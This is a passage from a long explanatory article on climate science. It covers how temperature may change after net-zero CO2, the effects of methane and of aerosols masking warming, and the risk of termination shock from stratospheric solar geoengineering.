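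Running the models more times cannot correct for limitations they share. Most of them omit carbon from thawing permafrost, which Sanderson and colleagues report could add 0.06 to 0.08°C to the ZEC after 100 years. Few include phosphorus, and most simulate soils in similar ways and represent tree death poorly. The small spread in the carbon effect may partly reflect these shared limitations.

This affects where scientists should look for improvements. In Sanderson and colleagues' fits, heat accounts for about 83% of the variance (0.137² as a share of 0.137² + 0.062²). Williams and colleagues, using the nine full ZECMIP models, attribute 58% to heat and 40% to carbon, and trace 78% of the carbon part to the land. Heat contributes more than carbon in both studies, but the size of the gap differs considerably. Sanderson and colleagues describe the two results as consistent, but they compare a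 ratio of standard deviations with a ratio of variances.

For heat, the ocean's slow timescale needs to be estimated more precisely. Fitted values range from 60 to 2,230 years because a 200-year simulation provides little information about a process that takes longer than that. Measurements of warming below 2,000 metres, where floats are still sparse, would narrow the range.

Williams and colleagues also ran a fast, simplified model 10 million times with varied settings and kept the 1,138 versions that matched the observed climate and carbon record. These versions gave a median ZEC50 of −0.10°C (5–95% range −0.47 to 0.43°C) with ZECMIP's 1% path and −0.06°C (−0.25 to 0.41°C) with the flat10 path. The medians agree well with the full models, but the ranges extend further on the warm side. Many more of the simplified versions have feedbacks that strengthen over time, as they would if the pattern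 effect faded, so the few full models may not cover everything that past observations allow.

Experts have drawn opposite conclusions from this kind of evidence. The review *The Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization* put the chance that the ZEC exceeds 15% of total warming at 1 in 6, and suggested that this probability might need to be raised. At 2°C of warming, 15% is 0.3°C, the top of the IPCC's likely range. In *Cooling after net zero*, Tarshish, Jeevanjee and Fung (2025) argue with more than 95% confidence that temperature falls after net zero. They trace the disagreement between estimates to two quantities, which describe how far the carbon cycle is from balance and how the ocean takes up heat, and use several lines of evidence to narrow the range of both. However, their work is a conference abstract, and their high confidence is hard to reconcile with the range that Williams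 and colleagues found among models that fit the historical record.

For most purposes, none of this changes the answer much. People now add about 0.27°C of warming per decade. In the average model, ending CO2 emissions would bring the CO2 part of that close to a halt. In the warmest ZECMIP model, warming over the following 50 years would be about as much as the world now adds in roughly 11. The UK model is a worrying exception. In the flat10 experiment, it warms by 0.58°C in the century after emissions stop, about as much as the old figure for an atmosphere held at constant composition, even though CO2 emissions are zero.

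Carbon budgets are far more sensitive to the ZEC. At 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, a ZEC of 0.19°C, one standard deviation in ZECMIP, is equivalent to about 420 billion tonnes, more than three times the 130 billion that remain for 1.5°C. Including even the mean ZEC of −0.07°C in the remaining budget would add about 155 billion tonnes, more than doubling it.

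## Warmer worlds, later centuries and other greenhouse gases

The near-zero average applies to the first 50 to 100 years after CO2 emissions stop at a moderate level of warming, and it excludes other greenhouse gases. A real phase-out may end at a higher temperature, will have effects that last far longer than a century, and will also involve methane and nitrous oxide.

### Stopping at 2°C or at 4°C

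In ZECMIP, the average ZEC50 was higher after larger emissions, which hints that the amount of warming matters. But each experiment used the same total emissions for every model, so the more sensitive models had warmed more by the time emissions stopped. After 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, a model whose warming per tonne is a third above the central value would have warmed by 2.2°C instead of 1.65°C.

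The Tipping Points Modelling Intercomparison Project (TIPMIP) removes this difference. Each modelling group chooses a constant rate of CO2 emissions that warms its own model by 2°C per century. With the central value, this rate is about 44 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, close to current emissions. When the model reaches a chosen level of warming, emissions drop to zero.

*State Dependence of Zero Emissions Commitment (ZEC) in Multi-Model TIPMIP Simulations* (Gibbs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares results across models. When emissions stop at 2°C of warming or below, the models behave similarly and the ZEC stays close to zero. At higher levels, the models differ more and most keep warming. Gibbs and colleagues call these comparisons preliminary.

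The preprint *Zero Emissions Commitment depends on warming level* gives results from one model, the UK's UKESM1.2, with emissions stopping at warming levels from 1.5 to 6°C. The ZEC is near zero up to 2°C. Above that it is positive and reaches 0.2 to 0.6°C after about 150 years. The UK model warmed unusually strongly in the earlier comparisons, so these numbers are probably towards the high end.

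In the Japanese model MIROC-ES2L, the sign of the zero-emissions commitment depends on how much the world has warmed when emissions stop. Watanabe and Watanabe (2026), in *Understanding mechanisms of the Zero Emission Commitment using MIROC-ES2L*, ran the model for 1,000 years with emissions of 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year, and started zero-emission runs from that simulation at warming levels between 2 and 8°C. Runs that began at lower levels tended to cool, and runs that began at higher levels warmed. The study found that the warming level affects both sides of the energy balance, changing how much ocean heat uptake weakens after emissions stop and how much carbon sinks reduce the forcing.

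A rough calculation shows why. Suppose people emit 44 billion tonnes of CO2 a year for either one century or two, then stop. The impulse-response formula of Joos and colleagues gives the CO2 level, the logarithmic formula gives the forcing, and the two-box model gives the unrealised warming, assuming the forcing grew steadily.

| | Stop after 100 years, at about 2°C | Stop after 200 years, at about 4°C |
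|---|---|---|
| CO2 when emissions stop | 577 ppm | 792 ppm |
| CO2 50 years later | 516 ppm | 718 ppm |
| Forcing lost in those 50 years | 0.60 W/m² | 0.53 W/m² |
| Unrealised warming when emissions stop | 1.1°C | 1.6°C |

If emissions stop after two centuries instead of one, the sinks remove only a little more CO2, 74 ppm instead of 61. Much of the CO2 removed in the first 50 years comes from recent emissions, which are the same in both cases. Removing each ppm also reduces the forcing by less at a high concentration, so the forcing falls by less even though more CO2 is removed. The unrealised warming is almost 50% larger. The net effect therefore shifts towards warming even in a calculation where the sinks never weaken, whereas in UKESM1.2 they weaken because the land stops taking up more carbon.

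The shift is probably gradual, and 2°C is just one of the levels at which the modellers chose to stop emissions. The models also reach 2°C through CO2 alone, whereas CO2 accounted for about three quarters of the net human forcing in 2025. If the real world reaches 2°C, it will probably have emitted somewhat less CO2 than in the models, which is mildly reassuring. At the recent rate of 0.27°C per decade, human-caused warming will reach 2°C shortly before 2050.

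Stopping emissions later would make it harder to bring the temperature back down. Cancelling a further 0.2 to 0.6°C of warming after emissions stop would require removing roughly 440 to 1,330 billion tonnes of CO2, or 10 to 30 years of emissions at the 2026 rate. This would only return the world to its temperature on the day emissions stopped.

### The following thousand years

In MIROC-ES2L, the temperature change over the first 200 years is a fair guide to the final change, since Watanabe and Watanabe's estimate for equilibrium is similar. In other models, the temperature changes direction. Frölicher and Paynter (2015), in *Extending the relationship between global warming and cumulative carbon emissions*, stopped emissions at 2°C in a full Earth system model from a US government laboratory. The model cooled for some decades, then warmed for centuries. After a thousand years, it was 0.5°C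 warmer than when emissions stopped.

An extra 0.5°C over a millennium averages only 0.05°C per century, but it matters for a temperature limit that people mean to keep permanently. Emissions that first cause 2°C of warming would eventually cause 2.5°C. By simple proportion, staying below 2°C for the whole millennium would require total emissions about 20% lower.

*Detectability of Post-Net Zero Climate Changes and the Effects of Delay* (King, Alastrué de Asenjo and colleagues, 2025) reports seven 1,000-year simulations with an Australian model, ACCESS-ESM-1.5. Each run follows a very-high-emissions scenario until CO2 emissions stop abruptly, at five-year intervals from 2030 in the first run to 2060 in the last. Methane, nitrous oxide and aerosols return to their 1850 levels at the same moment. King and colleagues say this is implausible, and use it to study how the climate behaves in general.

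The loss of the other greenhouse gases cools the planet at first, most noticeably in the runs where emissions stop early. The global average temperature then rises slowly for the rest of the millennium. This warming remains when King and colleagues exclude the first hundred years, so it is not just a rebound from the initial cooling.

Regional temperatures change more than the global average does. Within a few centuries, many places in the Southern Hemisphere warm detectably and many in the Northern Hemisphere cool detectably. King and colleagues compared the first 30 years of each run with every later 30-year period, and counted a change as detectable if there was less than a 5% probability that a difference so large would arise in an unchanged climate.

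The likely reason is that land and sea respond at different speeds. Land has little lag, so it tends to cool as CO2 declines, and most of the world's land is in the north. The Southern Ocean has warmed slowly because cold deep water keeps rising there, and it continues to warm for centuries. A stable global average can therefore include opposite regional trends, and a city in southern Australia may keep getting warmer long after global warming has almost stopped. Antarctic sea ice also keeps shrinking for centuries, while the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, recovers slightly in this model, though models disagree a great deal about that circulation.

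These drifts are modest compared with the effect of delay. Stopping emissions in 2060 instead of 2030 adds 608 billion tonnes of carbon, about 52 years of emissions at the 2025 rate. The coldest years in the 2060 run are then warmer than the hottest years in the 2030 run, and this remains true more than 900 years later. Even five more years of high emissions detectably change global temperature and sea ice at both poles. Between 2030 and 2035, however, the scenario emits 75 billion tonnes of carbon, which would take more than six years at the 2025 rate.

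Extremes are harder to tell apart. In the grid cell containing Melbourne, some of the hottest days at the start of the 2030 run would be within the normal range at the end of the 2060 run, though towards the cool end. Someone living there could not tell from one summer whether the world had stopped emitting early or late.

### What changes when the target covers every greenhouse gas

Net zero CO2 means that people remove as much CO2 as they emit. The Paris Agreement of 2015 aims for a balance of all greenhouse gases, which is a stricter condition. To add up the gases, governments convert each one into the amount of CO2 that would have the same effect on Earth's energy balance over 100 years. On that scale, a tonne of methane counts as about 28 tonnes of CO2.

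Converting methane emissions to CO2 equivalents is useful for accounting but hides a difference in how the two gases affect temperature. Because methane breaks down quickly, its concentration levels off if people emit the same amount every year. If they emit less, the concentration falls and some of the past warming is reversed. Cutting CO2 emissions does not reverse past warming in this way.

Farming would probably still produce some methane, from cattle and flooded rice fields. If 100 million tonnes a year remained, they would count as 2.8 billion tonnes of CO2, and to offset them people would have to remove that much more CO2 from the air than they emit each year. The steady methane emissions would cause hardly any new warming, but the removals would keep lowering CO2. Over a century the removals would total 280 billion tonnes, which at 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes means about 0.13°C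 of cooling. Nitrous oxide stays in the air for more than a century, so CO2 removal offsets its warming more closely than it does methane's.

Net zero for all greenhouse gases should therefore bring cooling in two ways. Methane's warming fades as its emissions fall towards the level that people cannot avoid, and net CO2 removal then continues for as long as people maintain net zero. Removing that much CO2 is a large undertaking, because 2.8 billion tonnes is 1,400 times the amount removed in 2025 by methods other than planting trees.

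The sum also assumes that removing a tonne of CO2 cools the planet by as much as emitting it warmed the planet, which may not hold after centuries of removal. Ocean Carbon & Biogeochemistry's *A heat burp breaks the assumed relationship of cumulative CO2 emissions* (2026) describes a simplified Earth system model in which the world cooled gradually under net-negative emissions until heat stored in the deep Southern Ocean suddenly returned to the surface. Once the surface has cooled enough, the deep ocean can warm it instead of drawing heat from it. The result comes from an idealised scenario in a single model, so it is a reason for caution about very long periods of removal, not a forecast.

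### Will temperature eventually fall?

Tarshish and colleagues are unusually confident, compared with the rest of the literature, that cooling would follow net zero. Their preprint gives a median estimate that warming would shrink by 40% over the centuries after net zero.

The published version appeared in *Nature Climate Change* in July 2026 with a different headline figure. According to *Net zero could put global temperatures on a long, slow decline* (2026), a summary from Harvard University's climate institute, the Salata Institute, reaching the Paris goal of net zero this century and then sustaining it would lower the global average temperature by at least 0.6°C over the following centuries.

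The first figure is a median and the second is a minimum, so they are not equivalent, even though 40% of 1.5°C is 0.6°C. The explanations also differ. The preprint's abstract attributes the cooling to imbalances in the carbon cycle and the ocean, while the Salata Institute stresses methane. In the institute's account, temperatures would level off if only CO2 were involved, but they fall because the warming from shorter-lived gases fades.

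Whether CO2 alone gives a plateau, a decline or a rise depends on the carbon and ocean terms, and simple algebra is enough to see how. This is not Tarshish and colleagues' own method. Let r be the realised warming fraction when emissions stop, and s the share of the forcing that remains once the ocean has taken up most of the carbon it can. If the forcing never fell, warming would eventually grow from T to T/r. Since the forcing does fall, the eventual warming is:

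T_final = T × s / r

The temperature falls in the end if s is smaller than r, and rises if s is larger.

For today's CO2 level, the ocean chemistry described earlier makes s about 0.45 after a thousand years. The value of r depends heavily on the pattern effect. Warming so far is 1.37°C, so r is 0.65 if warming at constant forcing eventually reaches 2.1°C, and 0.44 if a strong pattern effect raises that to 3.1°C. The table covers today's CO2 level and a peak of 800 ppm, which would fall to about 500 ppm.

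| CO2 when emissions stop | No pattern effect (r = 0.65) | Strong pattern effect (r = 0.44) |
|---|---|---|
| 426 ppm (s = 0.45) | About 30% less warming | Almost no change |
| 800 ppm (s = 0.56) | About 15% less warming | About 25% more warming |

So the same planet can cool by nearly a third or hardly at all, depending on how much eventual warming the recent pattern of sea temperatures has hidden. An estimate that doesn't correct for this hidden warming will tend to find that cooling is likely. The 25% of extra warming in the last cell happens to match Frölicher and Paynter's model, in which warming rose from 2 to 2.5°C. Getting that result from a peak at 2°C, where s is about 0.5, would require an r of about 0.4. Unless that model's sinks were unusually weak, much of its warming must still have been to come when emissions stopped.

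Much of the disagreement between Tarshish and colleagues and the models that keep warming could be due to different emissions pathways. Most of the warming in TIPMIP appears above 2°C, while a world that reaches the Paris goal this century might peak lower. TIPMIP also stops at net zero CO2, with no methane that could decline and no further CO2 removal. Its emissions stop abruptly, so r is lower when they stop than it would be after a gradual phase-out.

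These differences do not explain everything. In King and colleagues' model, all human-caused methane disappears at once, yet the planet still warms slowly over the rest of the millennium, including in the runs where emissions stop early. Fading methane brings a one-time cooling and cannot by itself guarantee centuries of decline in temperature. However, the model includes no net CO2 removal after emissions stop. Removing 2.8 billion tonnes a year for three centuries would cool the planet by almost 0.4°C, which could outweigh slow warming. If people reached net zero for all greenhouse gases and then stopped removing CO2, a long decline would depend only on the carbon and ocean terms, on which the models disagree.

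Temperatures seem more likely than not to fall if the world sustains net zero for all greenhouse gases after warming peaks below 2°C, but the pattern effect seems too uncertain to justify more than 95% confidence. The decline would be slow, since 0.6°C over three centuries is 0.02°C per decade, less than a tenth of the current rate of warming. People alive when the world reached net zero would therefore spend the rest of their lives at close to the peak temperature.

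## Aerosols and the warming they hide

Burning coal and oil releases sulphur along with CO2. The sulphur forms reflective particles in the air, which currently hide about half a degree of warming. If the burning stopped, the particles would be gone within weeks, while most of the CO2 would remain. Estimates of a near-zero zero emissions commitment come from experiments that change only CO2, so they leave this effect out.

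### How particles cool the planet

Chimneys emit sulphur as sulphur dioxide, a gas that reacts in the air to form tiny sulphate particles. These scatter some sunlight back to space before it can warm the ground. Soot, or black carbon, absorbs sunlight instead. It warms the air around it and darkens snow.

Fires and engines often release scattering and absorbing particles together, so their effects largely cancel in clear air. Wood, Vogt and McCoy (2024), in *Aggressive Aerosol Mitigation Policies Reduce Chances of Keeping Global Warming to Below 2C*, separated the effect of particles from the effect of warming in projections from 18 climate models. The changes from scattering and absorbing particles cancelled almost exactly in cloud-free air, so nearly all of the future change in aerosol forcing came through clouds.

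Cloud droplets form when water vapour condenses on particles. When the air holds more particles, the same amount of water forms more droplets, and each is smaller. Dividing the water among eight times as many droplets halves their radius and doubles their total surface area, so the cloud reflects more sunlight. This is called the Twomey effect, and it always cools. Smaller droplets are also slower to merge into rain, which can make a cloud last longer, but they evaporate more easily, which can thin it. These adjustments can warm or cool, depending on the weather and the type of cloud, and they make aerosol forcing hard to estimate.

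A tonne of sulphur also affects clouds more in clean air than in dirty air. For the same amount of cloud water, increasing the number of droplets from 100 to 800 per cubic centimetre doubles their total surface area, but doubling it again takes 6,400. Sulphur from ships in mid-ocean can therefore affect clouds more than the same amount from a power station in a polluted region.

In 2025 people emitted about 69 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, but rain washes most of the resulting particles out of the air within days or weeks. If they last a week on average, the air holds particles from only one week of emissions at any time, or about 1.3 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide. By contrast, the extra CO2 that has built up in the air since 1750 equals about 27 years of emissions at the 2025 rate. Almost all of the cooling from sulphur therefore ends soon after people stop emitting it.

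Hausfather (2025), in *How human-caused aerosols are ‘masking’ global warming*, puts the total hidden warming at about 0.5°C. Without aerosols, the world would be close to 2°C above pre-industrial levels instead of about 1.4°C. The effects of the main types up to 2019, adapted from the IPCC, are:

| Type of particle | Main sources | Effect on global temperature | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphate | Coal, oil and burning plants | −0.5°C | −0.9 to −0.1°C |
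| Organic carbon | Burning plants, biofuels | −0.1°C | −0.2 to 0°C |
| Nitrate and ammonia | Vehicles, industry, farming | −0.02°C | −0.05 to 0.01°C |
| Black carbon | Diesel, coal, burning plants | +0.1°C | −0.1 to 0.3°C |

Hausfather also divides the cooling by mechanism. Most of the cooling, and most of the uncertainty, comes from the effect of aerosols on clouds, estimated at 0.42°C (range 0.11 to 1°C). The direct effect is 0.13°C (range 0 to 0.31°C).

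### When every emission stops at once

In *Climate commitment in an uncertain world* (2011), Armour and Roe worked out what would happen if all human emissions stopped. They accepted that temperature would stay roughly level if only CO2 emissions stopped, but objected that the studies behind this result had overlooked aerosols and the other greenhouse gases.

Forcing would change first. The central estimate of total human forcing at the time was 1.6 W/m², and without aerosols the forcing would rise to about 3 W/m² within weeks. This new level is fairly certain because it depends only on greenhouse gases. The size of the rise is much less certain because it equals the magnitude of the aerosol forcing, which could have been anywhere from −0.5 to −2.2 W/m². In a draft of the paper, Armour and Roe calculated that the surface would quickly warm by 0.1 to 1°C.

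The high end comes from strong aerosol cooling, which means a large jump in temperature when the aerosols are gone. Strong cooling also implies a sensitive climate, because a weak total forcing must then have caused all the warming so far. Hare and Meinshausen had varied aerosol forcing and sensitivity independently. Armour and Roe objected that the combination of the two has to match the observed warming and ocean heat, and that treating them as independent makes the range of outcomes too narrow.

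The jump does not last, mainly because of methane. Human methane emissions account for most of the 0.57 W/m² of forcing from that gas, and once they stop, the excess decays on a timescale of about ten years. Some 37% of it is left after a decade and 5% after three. Methane also helps to form ozone near the ground and water vapour in the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, and both decline with it. Other pollutants that form ozone disappear much sooner. The 2025 forcings add up as follows:

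Methane, ozone and stratospheric water vapour: 0.57 + 0.48 + 0.05 = 1.10 W/m²

Aerosols: −0.96 W/m²

After emissions stop, the cooling from losing short-lived warming agents eventually slightly exceeds the warming from losing aerosols. But the aerosols disappear within weeks, while methane takes decades, so for some years most of the aerosol cooling is gone and much of the methane remains. Temperature peaks during those years and then declines.

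### Why the long-run range was so wide

Armour and Roe also calculated the temperature at which the planet would finally settle, after the ocean had stopped taking up heat. The formula needs no climate model:

T∞ = R∞ × T / (R − H)

T is the warming so far, R is the present forcing (F in the energy balance), and H is the present heat uptake (N in the energy balance). This makes (R − H) / T equal to λ, the extra heat shed per degree of warming. R∞ is the forcing that remains in the long run, almost all of it from CO2 that stays in the air for thousands of years. Dividing R∞ by λ gives the final warming.

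Their values were 0.76°C for T and 0.74 W/m² for H, with roughly 0.8 W/m² for R∞. The only badly known quantity was R, because of the aerosols. Putting different values of R into the formula gives the following results, with the climate sensitivity that each one implies:

| Present forcing R | R − H | Final warming T∞ | Implied ECS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 W/m² | 1.66 W/m² | 0.4°C | 1.7°C |
| 1.6 W/m² | 0.86 W/m² | 0.7°C | 3.3°C |
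| 1.2 W/m² | 0.46 W/m² | 1.3°C | 6°C |
| 1.0 W/m² | 0.26 W/m² | 2.3°C | 11°C |
| 0.9 W/m² | 0.16 W/m² | 3.8°C | 18°C |
| 0.8 W/m² | 0.06 W/m² | 10°C | 47°C |

Each step down in R adds more warming than the one before. As R approaches H, the denominator approaches zero and the calculated warming grows without limit. At R = H, the planet would have warmed by 0.76°C without shedding any extra heat, so even a small remaining forcing would warm it indefinitely.

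In the same draft, Armour and Roe's range for the final warming was 0.3 to 6.1°C above pre-industrial. The lower end is solid because some CO2 forcing always remains. The formula therefore cannot give zero, and the climate does not return to its pre-industrial state while that CO2 stays in the air. The upper end is less solid because, with 0.8 W/m² of remaining forcing, 6.1°C requires an ECS of about 28°C. Evidence from ice ages and individual feedbacks puts the ECS at roughly 2 to 5°C, which would give a final warming of 0.4 to 1.1°C. Armour and Roe also got a narrower range from a similar comparison, but they warned against relying on it while measurements of the forcing still allowed much more warming. The 6.1°C is best read as the highest warming that the energy budget alone could not rule out at the time.

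That limit has since come down a great deal. The estimated range for aerosol forcing is now −1.58 to −0.40 W/m², about 30% narrower than the one they used. For 2025, T is 1.37°C, H is 1.12 W/m² and R is 3.10 W/m², with a range from 2.35 to 3.83. If CO2 eventually falls to about 337 ppm, R∞ is 1.03 W/m². The central result is:

1.03 × 1.37 / (3.10 − 1.12) = 0.7°C

Across the range for R, it runs from 0.5 to 1.1°C.

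Better knowledge of aerosols explains only part of the fall from 6.1°C. With the old aerosol range and today's values for everything else, the formula gives 0.6 to 1.9°C, so most of the fall came from continued growth in greenhouse gas forcing, which raised R well above H.

The new range is also too narrow, because it treats heat uptake as exactly known and feedbacks as constant. Heat uptake at the top of its own range would raise the upper limit to about 1.6°C. A pattern effect as large as Zhou and colleagues estimated would raise it above 2°C even without the higher heat uptake.

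The central value of 0.7°C is about half of today's warming. It is lower than the long-run figures for CO2 alone because the other greenhouse gases and the aerosols now have a net warming effect, which also disappears.

### A sudden stop and a slow one

Smith, Forster and colleagues (2019), in *Current fossil fuel infrastructure does not yet commit us to 1.5 °C warming*, simulated an end to all emissions in 2018 using FaIR, a simple climate model that calculates temperature directly from emissions. They ran it 1,000 times with different settings and kept the 310 or so runs that matched the observed warming. In three quarters of these runs, the temperature peaked no more than 0.25°C above its level when emissions stopped, and in 9% it peaked more than 0.4°C above that level. By 2100, 82% of the runs were cooler than when emissions stopped. The strength of aerosol cooling explained 40 to 60%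 of the variance in peak warming, more than any other factor.

Matthews and Zickfeld found in 2012 that the world would still be warmer at the end of the century. Smith and colleagues give two reasons why their own result differs. The older model's carbon sinks weakened more as the planet warmed, and it assumed stronger aerosol cooling, between −1.0 and −1.5 W/m², whereas their estimates ranged from −0.2 to −1.4 W/m².

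If all emissions stop at the start of 2021, FaIR's median temperature peaks 0.22°C above its 2020 level, assuming a central aerosol forcing of −1.2 W/m². It stays above the 2020 level for about 18 years, then falls to 0.4°C below it by 2100. If only CO2 emissions stop, temperature stays within 0.1°C of its 2020 level throughout the century. The calculation leaves out thawing permafrost and most of the possible pattern effect, so it may overstate the later cooling.

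Whether the world is already committed to 1.5°C therefore depends on which emissions stop. In the same calculation, emissions up to 2021 had a 42% chance of making warming peak at 1.5°C or more, but only a 5% chance of keeping it that high in 2100. Warming reached 1.37°C in 2025. Stopping all emissions from there would probably push it a little above 1.5°C for a decade or two, even though the cooling effect of aerosols is somewhat weaker now, while stopping only CO2 emissions would not push it above 1.5°C in the average model.

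Smith and colleagues also modelled a more realistic phase-out, in which people replace machinery with clean alternatives as it wears out. This ends most CO2 emissions in about 40 years. Temperature doesn't jump in this scenario, because sulphur and methane emissions both decline gradually. It still rises, because people go on emitting CO2 in the meantime, and in the median case it peaks when CO2 emissions are close to zero.

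A phase-out eventually exposes the same half a degree of warming, but slowly enough for falling methane to offset it. Spread evenly over 40 years, the loss of 0.96 W/m² of aerosol cooling amounts to 0.24 W/m² per decade. IGCC estimates that falling sulphur emissions added about 0.1 W/m² over 2020–2025, which is nearly as fast, even though CO2 was not being phased out.

Greenhouse gas cuts have to accompany cleaner air, because a power station can filter out its sulphur and still emit all of its CO2. Wood and colleagues separated the effects of the two by combining a rapid air clean-up with different greenhouse gas scenarios. Under strong greenhouse gas cuts, the clean-up raised the chance of reaching 2°C by 2050 from near zero to 6%. Under a middle scenario, which they consider more likely, it raised the chance from 30% to 80%. They found these increases even though their near-term changes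 in aerosol forcing were 30 to 50% weaker than earlier published values. The exact probabilities depend on where warming in the middle scenario falls relative to 2°C, because a small change in temperature near a threshold greatly changes the odds of crossing it.

### Cleaner air since 2006

Falling aerosol emissions are already unmasking warming. Hausfather estimates that global sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by 40% since 2006. Europe and the United States cut theirs from 68 million tonnes a year in 1973 to 3.3 million today. They made most of those cuts before 2006, but China's growing use of coal offset much of the later ones. China then cut its own emissions by more than 70%, from 38 million tonnes in 2006 to about 10 million, while India's are still rising.

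Hausfather used FaIR, a simple climate model, to estimate that China's aerosol cuts have exposed 0.06°C of warming, with a range of 0.02 to 0.13°C, and that cuts elsewhere on land added another 0.03°C. A separate group used eight full Earth system models and found 0.07°C for China's cuts. The close agreement on China is reassuring because FaIR treats chemistry and clouds very simply.

Ships are a smaller source of aerosols but receive more attention. In 2020 the International Maritime Organization, the UN body that regulates shipping, sharply lowered the limit on sulphur in marine fuel, and sulphur emissions from ships fell by 65 to 80%, depending on the inventory. Hausfather compared eight estimates of the resulting forcing. Most were between 0.11 and 0.14 W/m², one was 0.08, and the outlier, from Hansen and colleagues, was 0.5. Giving each study equal weight, Hausfather estimated 0.04°C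 of warming by 2025, with a range of 0.02 to 0.16°C. The upper end of that range is high largely because of the Hansen estimate.

The outlier is hard to reconcile with the broader estimates because it is about five times as large as IGCC's figure for all the sulphur cuts of 2020–2025 combined. It would be more plausible if total aerosol cooling were much stronger than most estimates suggest, which would also imply a more sensitive climate.

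Altogether, Hausfather attributes about 0.14°C of the roughly 0.5°C of warming since 2007 to falling sulphur emissions. A newer estimate concerns how much the warming has sped up. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The role of reduced aerosol masking from air pollutant emission reductions*, used two climate models to simulate the pollution cuts of 2013–2023. The cuts added 0.16 W/m² of forcing, with 0.07 from China, 0.05 from shipping and 0.05 from other land areas. This caused 0.044°C of warming over the decade. Over the same period the world warmed 0.084°C per decade faster than in 1970–2012, and the ratio of those two numbers is the headline result:

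0.044 / 0.084 = 52%

The 52% (range 14 to 90%) is a share of the acceleration, not of the total warming. The 0.044°C per decade is about a sixth of the current warming rate of 0.27°C per decade, and greenhouse gases account for most of the rest.

Even the wide range probably understates the uncertainty. Its ends, 14% and 90%, equal the low and high estimates of the warming, 0.012 and 0.076°C, divided by the same 0.084. Wang and colleagues thus seem to treat the acceleration as exactly known, although a ten-year trend that ends in 2023, at the start of an El Niño, is itself uncertain.

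In Science Media Centre Spain's *Although reducing aerosol emissions improves air quality and public health* (2026), Esteban Rodríguez Guisado of Spain's weather agency recommended saying "approximately half" and wanted to see the result in more than two models. He thinks the results mean that most of the warming from these cuts has already happened, while the oceanographer Anna Cabré, also quoted there, expects a substantial part still to come because the ocean warms slowly. In the two-box model, the fast part of the warming takes years and the slow part takes centuries, which supports Rodríguez Guisado for the next couple of decades and Cabré for the long run. Neither view covers future cuts, which could remove the aerosol cooling that remains, and most of it does remain.

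IGCC reports that aerosol cooling weakened by 10%, from −1.07 W/m² in 2024 to −0.96 W/m² in 2025. Most of the change came from a drop in smoke after heavy burning in 2023 and 2024, and smoke could increase again in the next bad fire year. Sulphur cuts from clean-air rules are more likely to last.

Aerosol pollution is still worth cutting, because it contributes to millions of early deaths each year. Hausfather reports that China's cuts prevent hundreds of thousands of these deaths annually. In a University of Washington release on the 2011 paper, one of its two scientists rejected continuing to emit aerosols and said "we should be smart in how we stop emitting". Methane is the obvious place to start offsetting the added warming, because cutting it slows warming quickly. Halving human methane emissions would eventually remove roughly 0.25 W/m² of forcing, more than the pollution cuts of 2013–2023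 added. IGCC estimates that cutting methane and CO2 together could halve the rate of warming within two decades.

### Putting particles up on purpose

Some researchers have proposed replacing this accidental cooling with deliberate cooling. This form of solar geoengineering would use aircraft to spray sulphate or similar particles into the stratosphere, where no rain washes them out. The particles last about a year there, compared with about a week in the lower atmosphere, so the same cooling would need much less material. Large volcanic eruptions, which cool the planet for a few years, show that the basic idea works.

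Aerosols used for solar geoengineering would hide the warming from greenhouse gases without removing the gases. If people used them to hide a large amount of warming for decades and then stopped, the hidden warming would appear quickly. *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) defines termination shock as this rapid and substantial rise in temperature.

How fast it would come depends on two delays. The particles have to settle out, and the surface has to warm. After a month 92% of the particles would still be up, and it would take more than eight months to lose half. As for the surface, climate models that undergo a sudden change in forcing complete about 7% of their eventual warming in a month, a quarter in a year, half in a decade and three quarters in a century. Putting a one-year particle lifetime into the two-box model combines both delays:

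| Time since spraying stopped | Particles left | Hidden warming that has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 61% | 1–2% |
| 1 year | 37% | 5% |
| 2 years | 14% | 14% |
| 5 years | 1% | 38% |
| 10 years | 0% | 55% |

The values in the first few rows are probably too low, perhaps by half, because full climate models respond faster in the first year than the two-box model does. By the tenth year the two agree well. If the particles were hiding 2°C of eventual warming, about 1.1°C would appear within a decade, which is four times the present rate. Any warming from new emissions would add to this. Ecosystems and farms would have far less time to adjust than under ordinary climate change.

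Parker and Irvine think termination shock is a real danger but that people have overestimated how likely it is. It requires that the particles hide a lot of warming and that spraying stops suddenly and stays off. If the particles hid less than about 0.4°C, stopping would not cause a shock, because only half of that warming would return in the first decade, and 0.2°C per decade is no faster than the warming in an optimistic emissions scenario. With a larger programme, people would still have several months to resume spraying before temperatures rose much. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* puts this window at a year or two. Brightening clouds over the sea, an alternative method, would leave only weeks, because particles in the lower atmosphere wash out in days.

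Several months is long enough for a backup fleet to take over. To prevent this, an attacker would have to disable hundreds of aircraft at many airfields and keep every other capable country from stepping in. A lack of money is also unlikely to stop the programme. Parker and Irvine assume that equipment would cost $50 billion and operations $12.5 billion a year. On those figures, China or the United States could lose 70% of its economy and still run the programme alone for less than 1% of what was left. By comparison, the Second World War cut Europe's output by 21%.

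People could also end the programme without sudden warming by reducing the spraying slowly. To keep the extra warming to 0.2°C per decade, they would need to spread the reduction over 50 years for each degree of warming the spraying had hidden.

This answer works well for accidents and attacks but less well for politics. Governments often fail to take cheap precautions against foreseeable disasters, and Parker and Irvine themselves cite the levees of New Orleans and the nuclear plant at Fukushima. If spraying turned out to cause droughts in poor countries, the same spread of capacity that prevents a sudden stop would also prevent those countries from ending it. Backup aircraft would not help after a nuclear war or a pandemic bad enough to disable every capable state at once. Rapid warming would then bring the survivors a second catastrophe. Parker and Irvine reply that losing farming or medicine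 would do the same. That is true, but societies have not yet chosen to depend on spraying as they already depend on farming and medicine.

To safely phase out spraying that masks 2°C of warming, people would have to keep spraying for a century after deciding to stop. By the end they would have the full 2°C anyway, unless they had meanwhile removed the CO2 responsible. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, that is about 4,400 billion tonnes of CO2, or a century of emissions at the 2026 rate.

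## The dispute over high climate sensitivity since 2023

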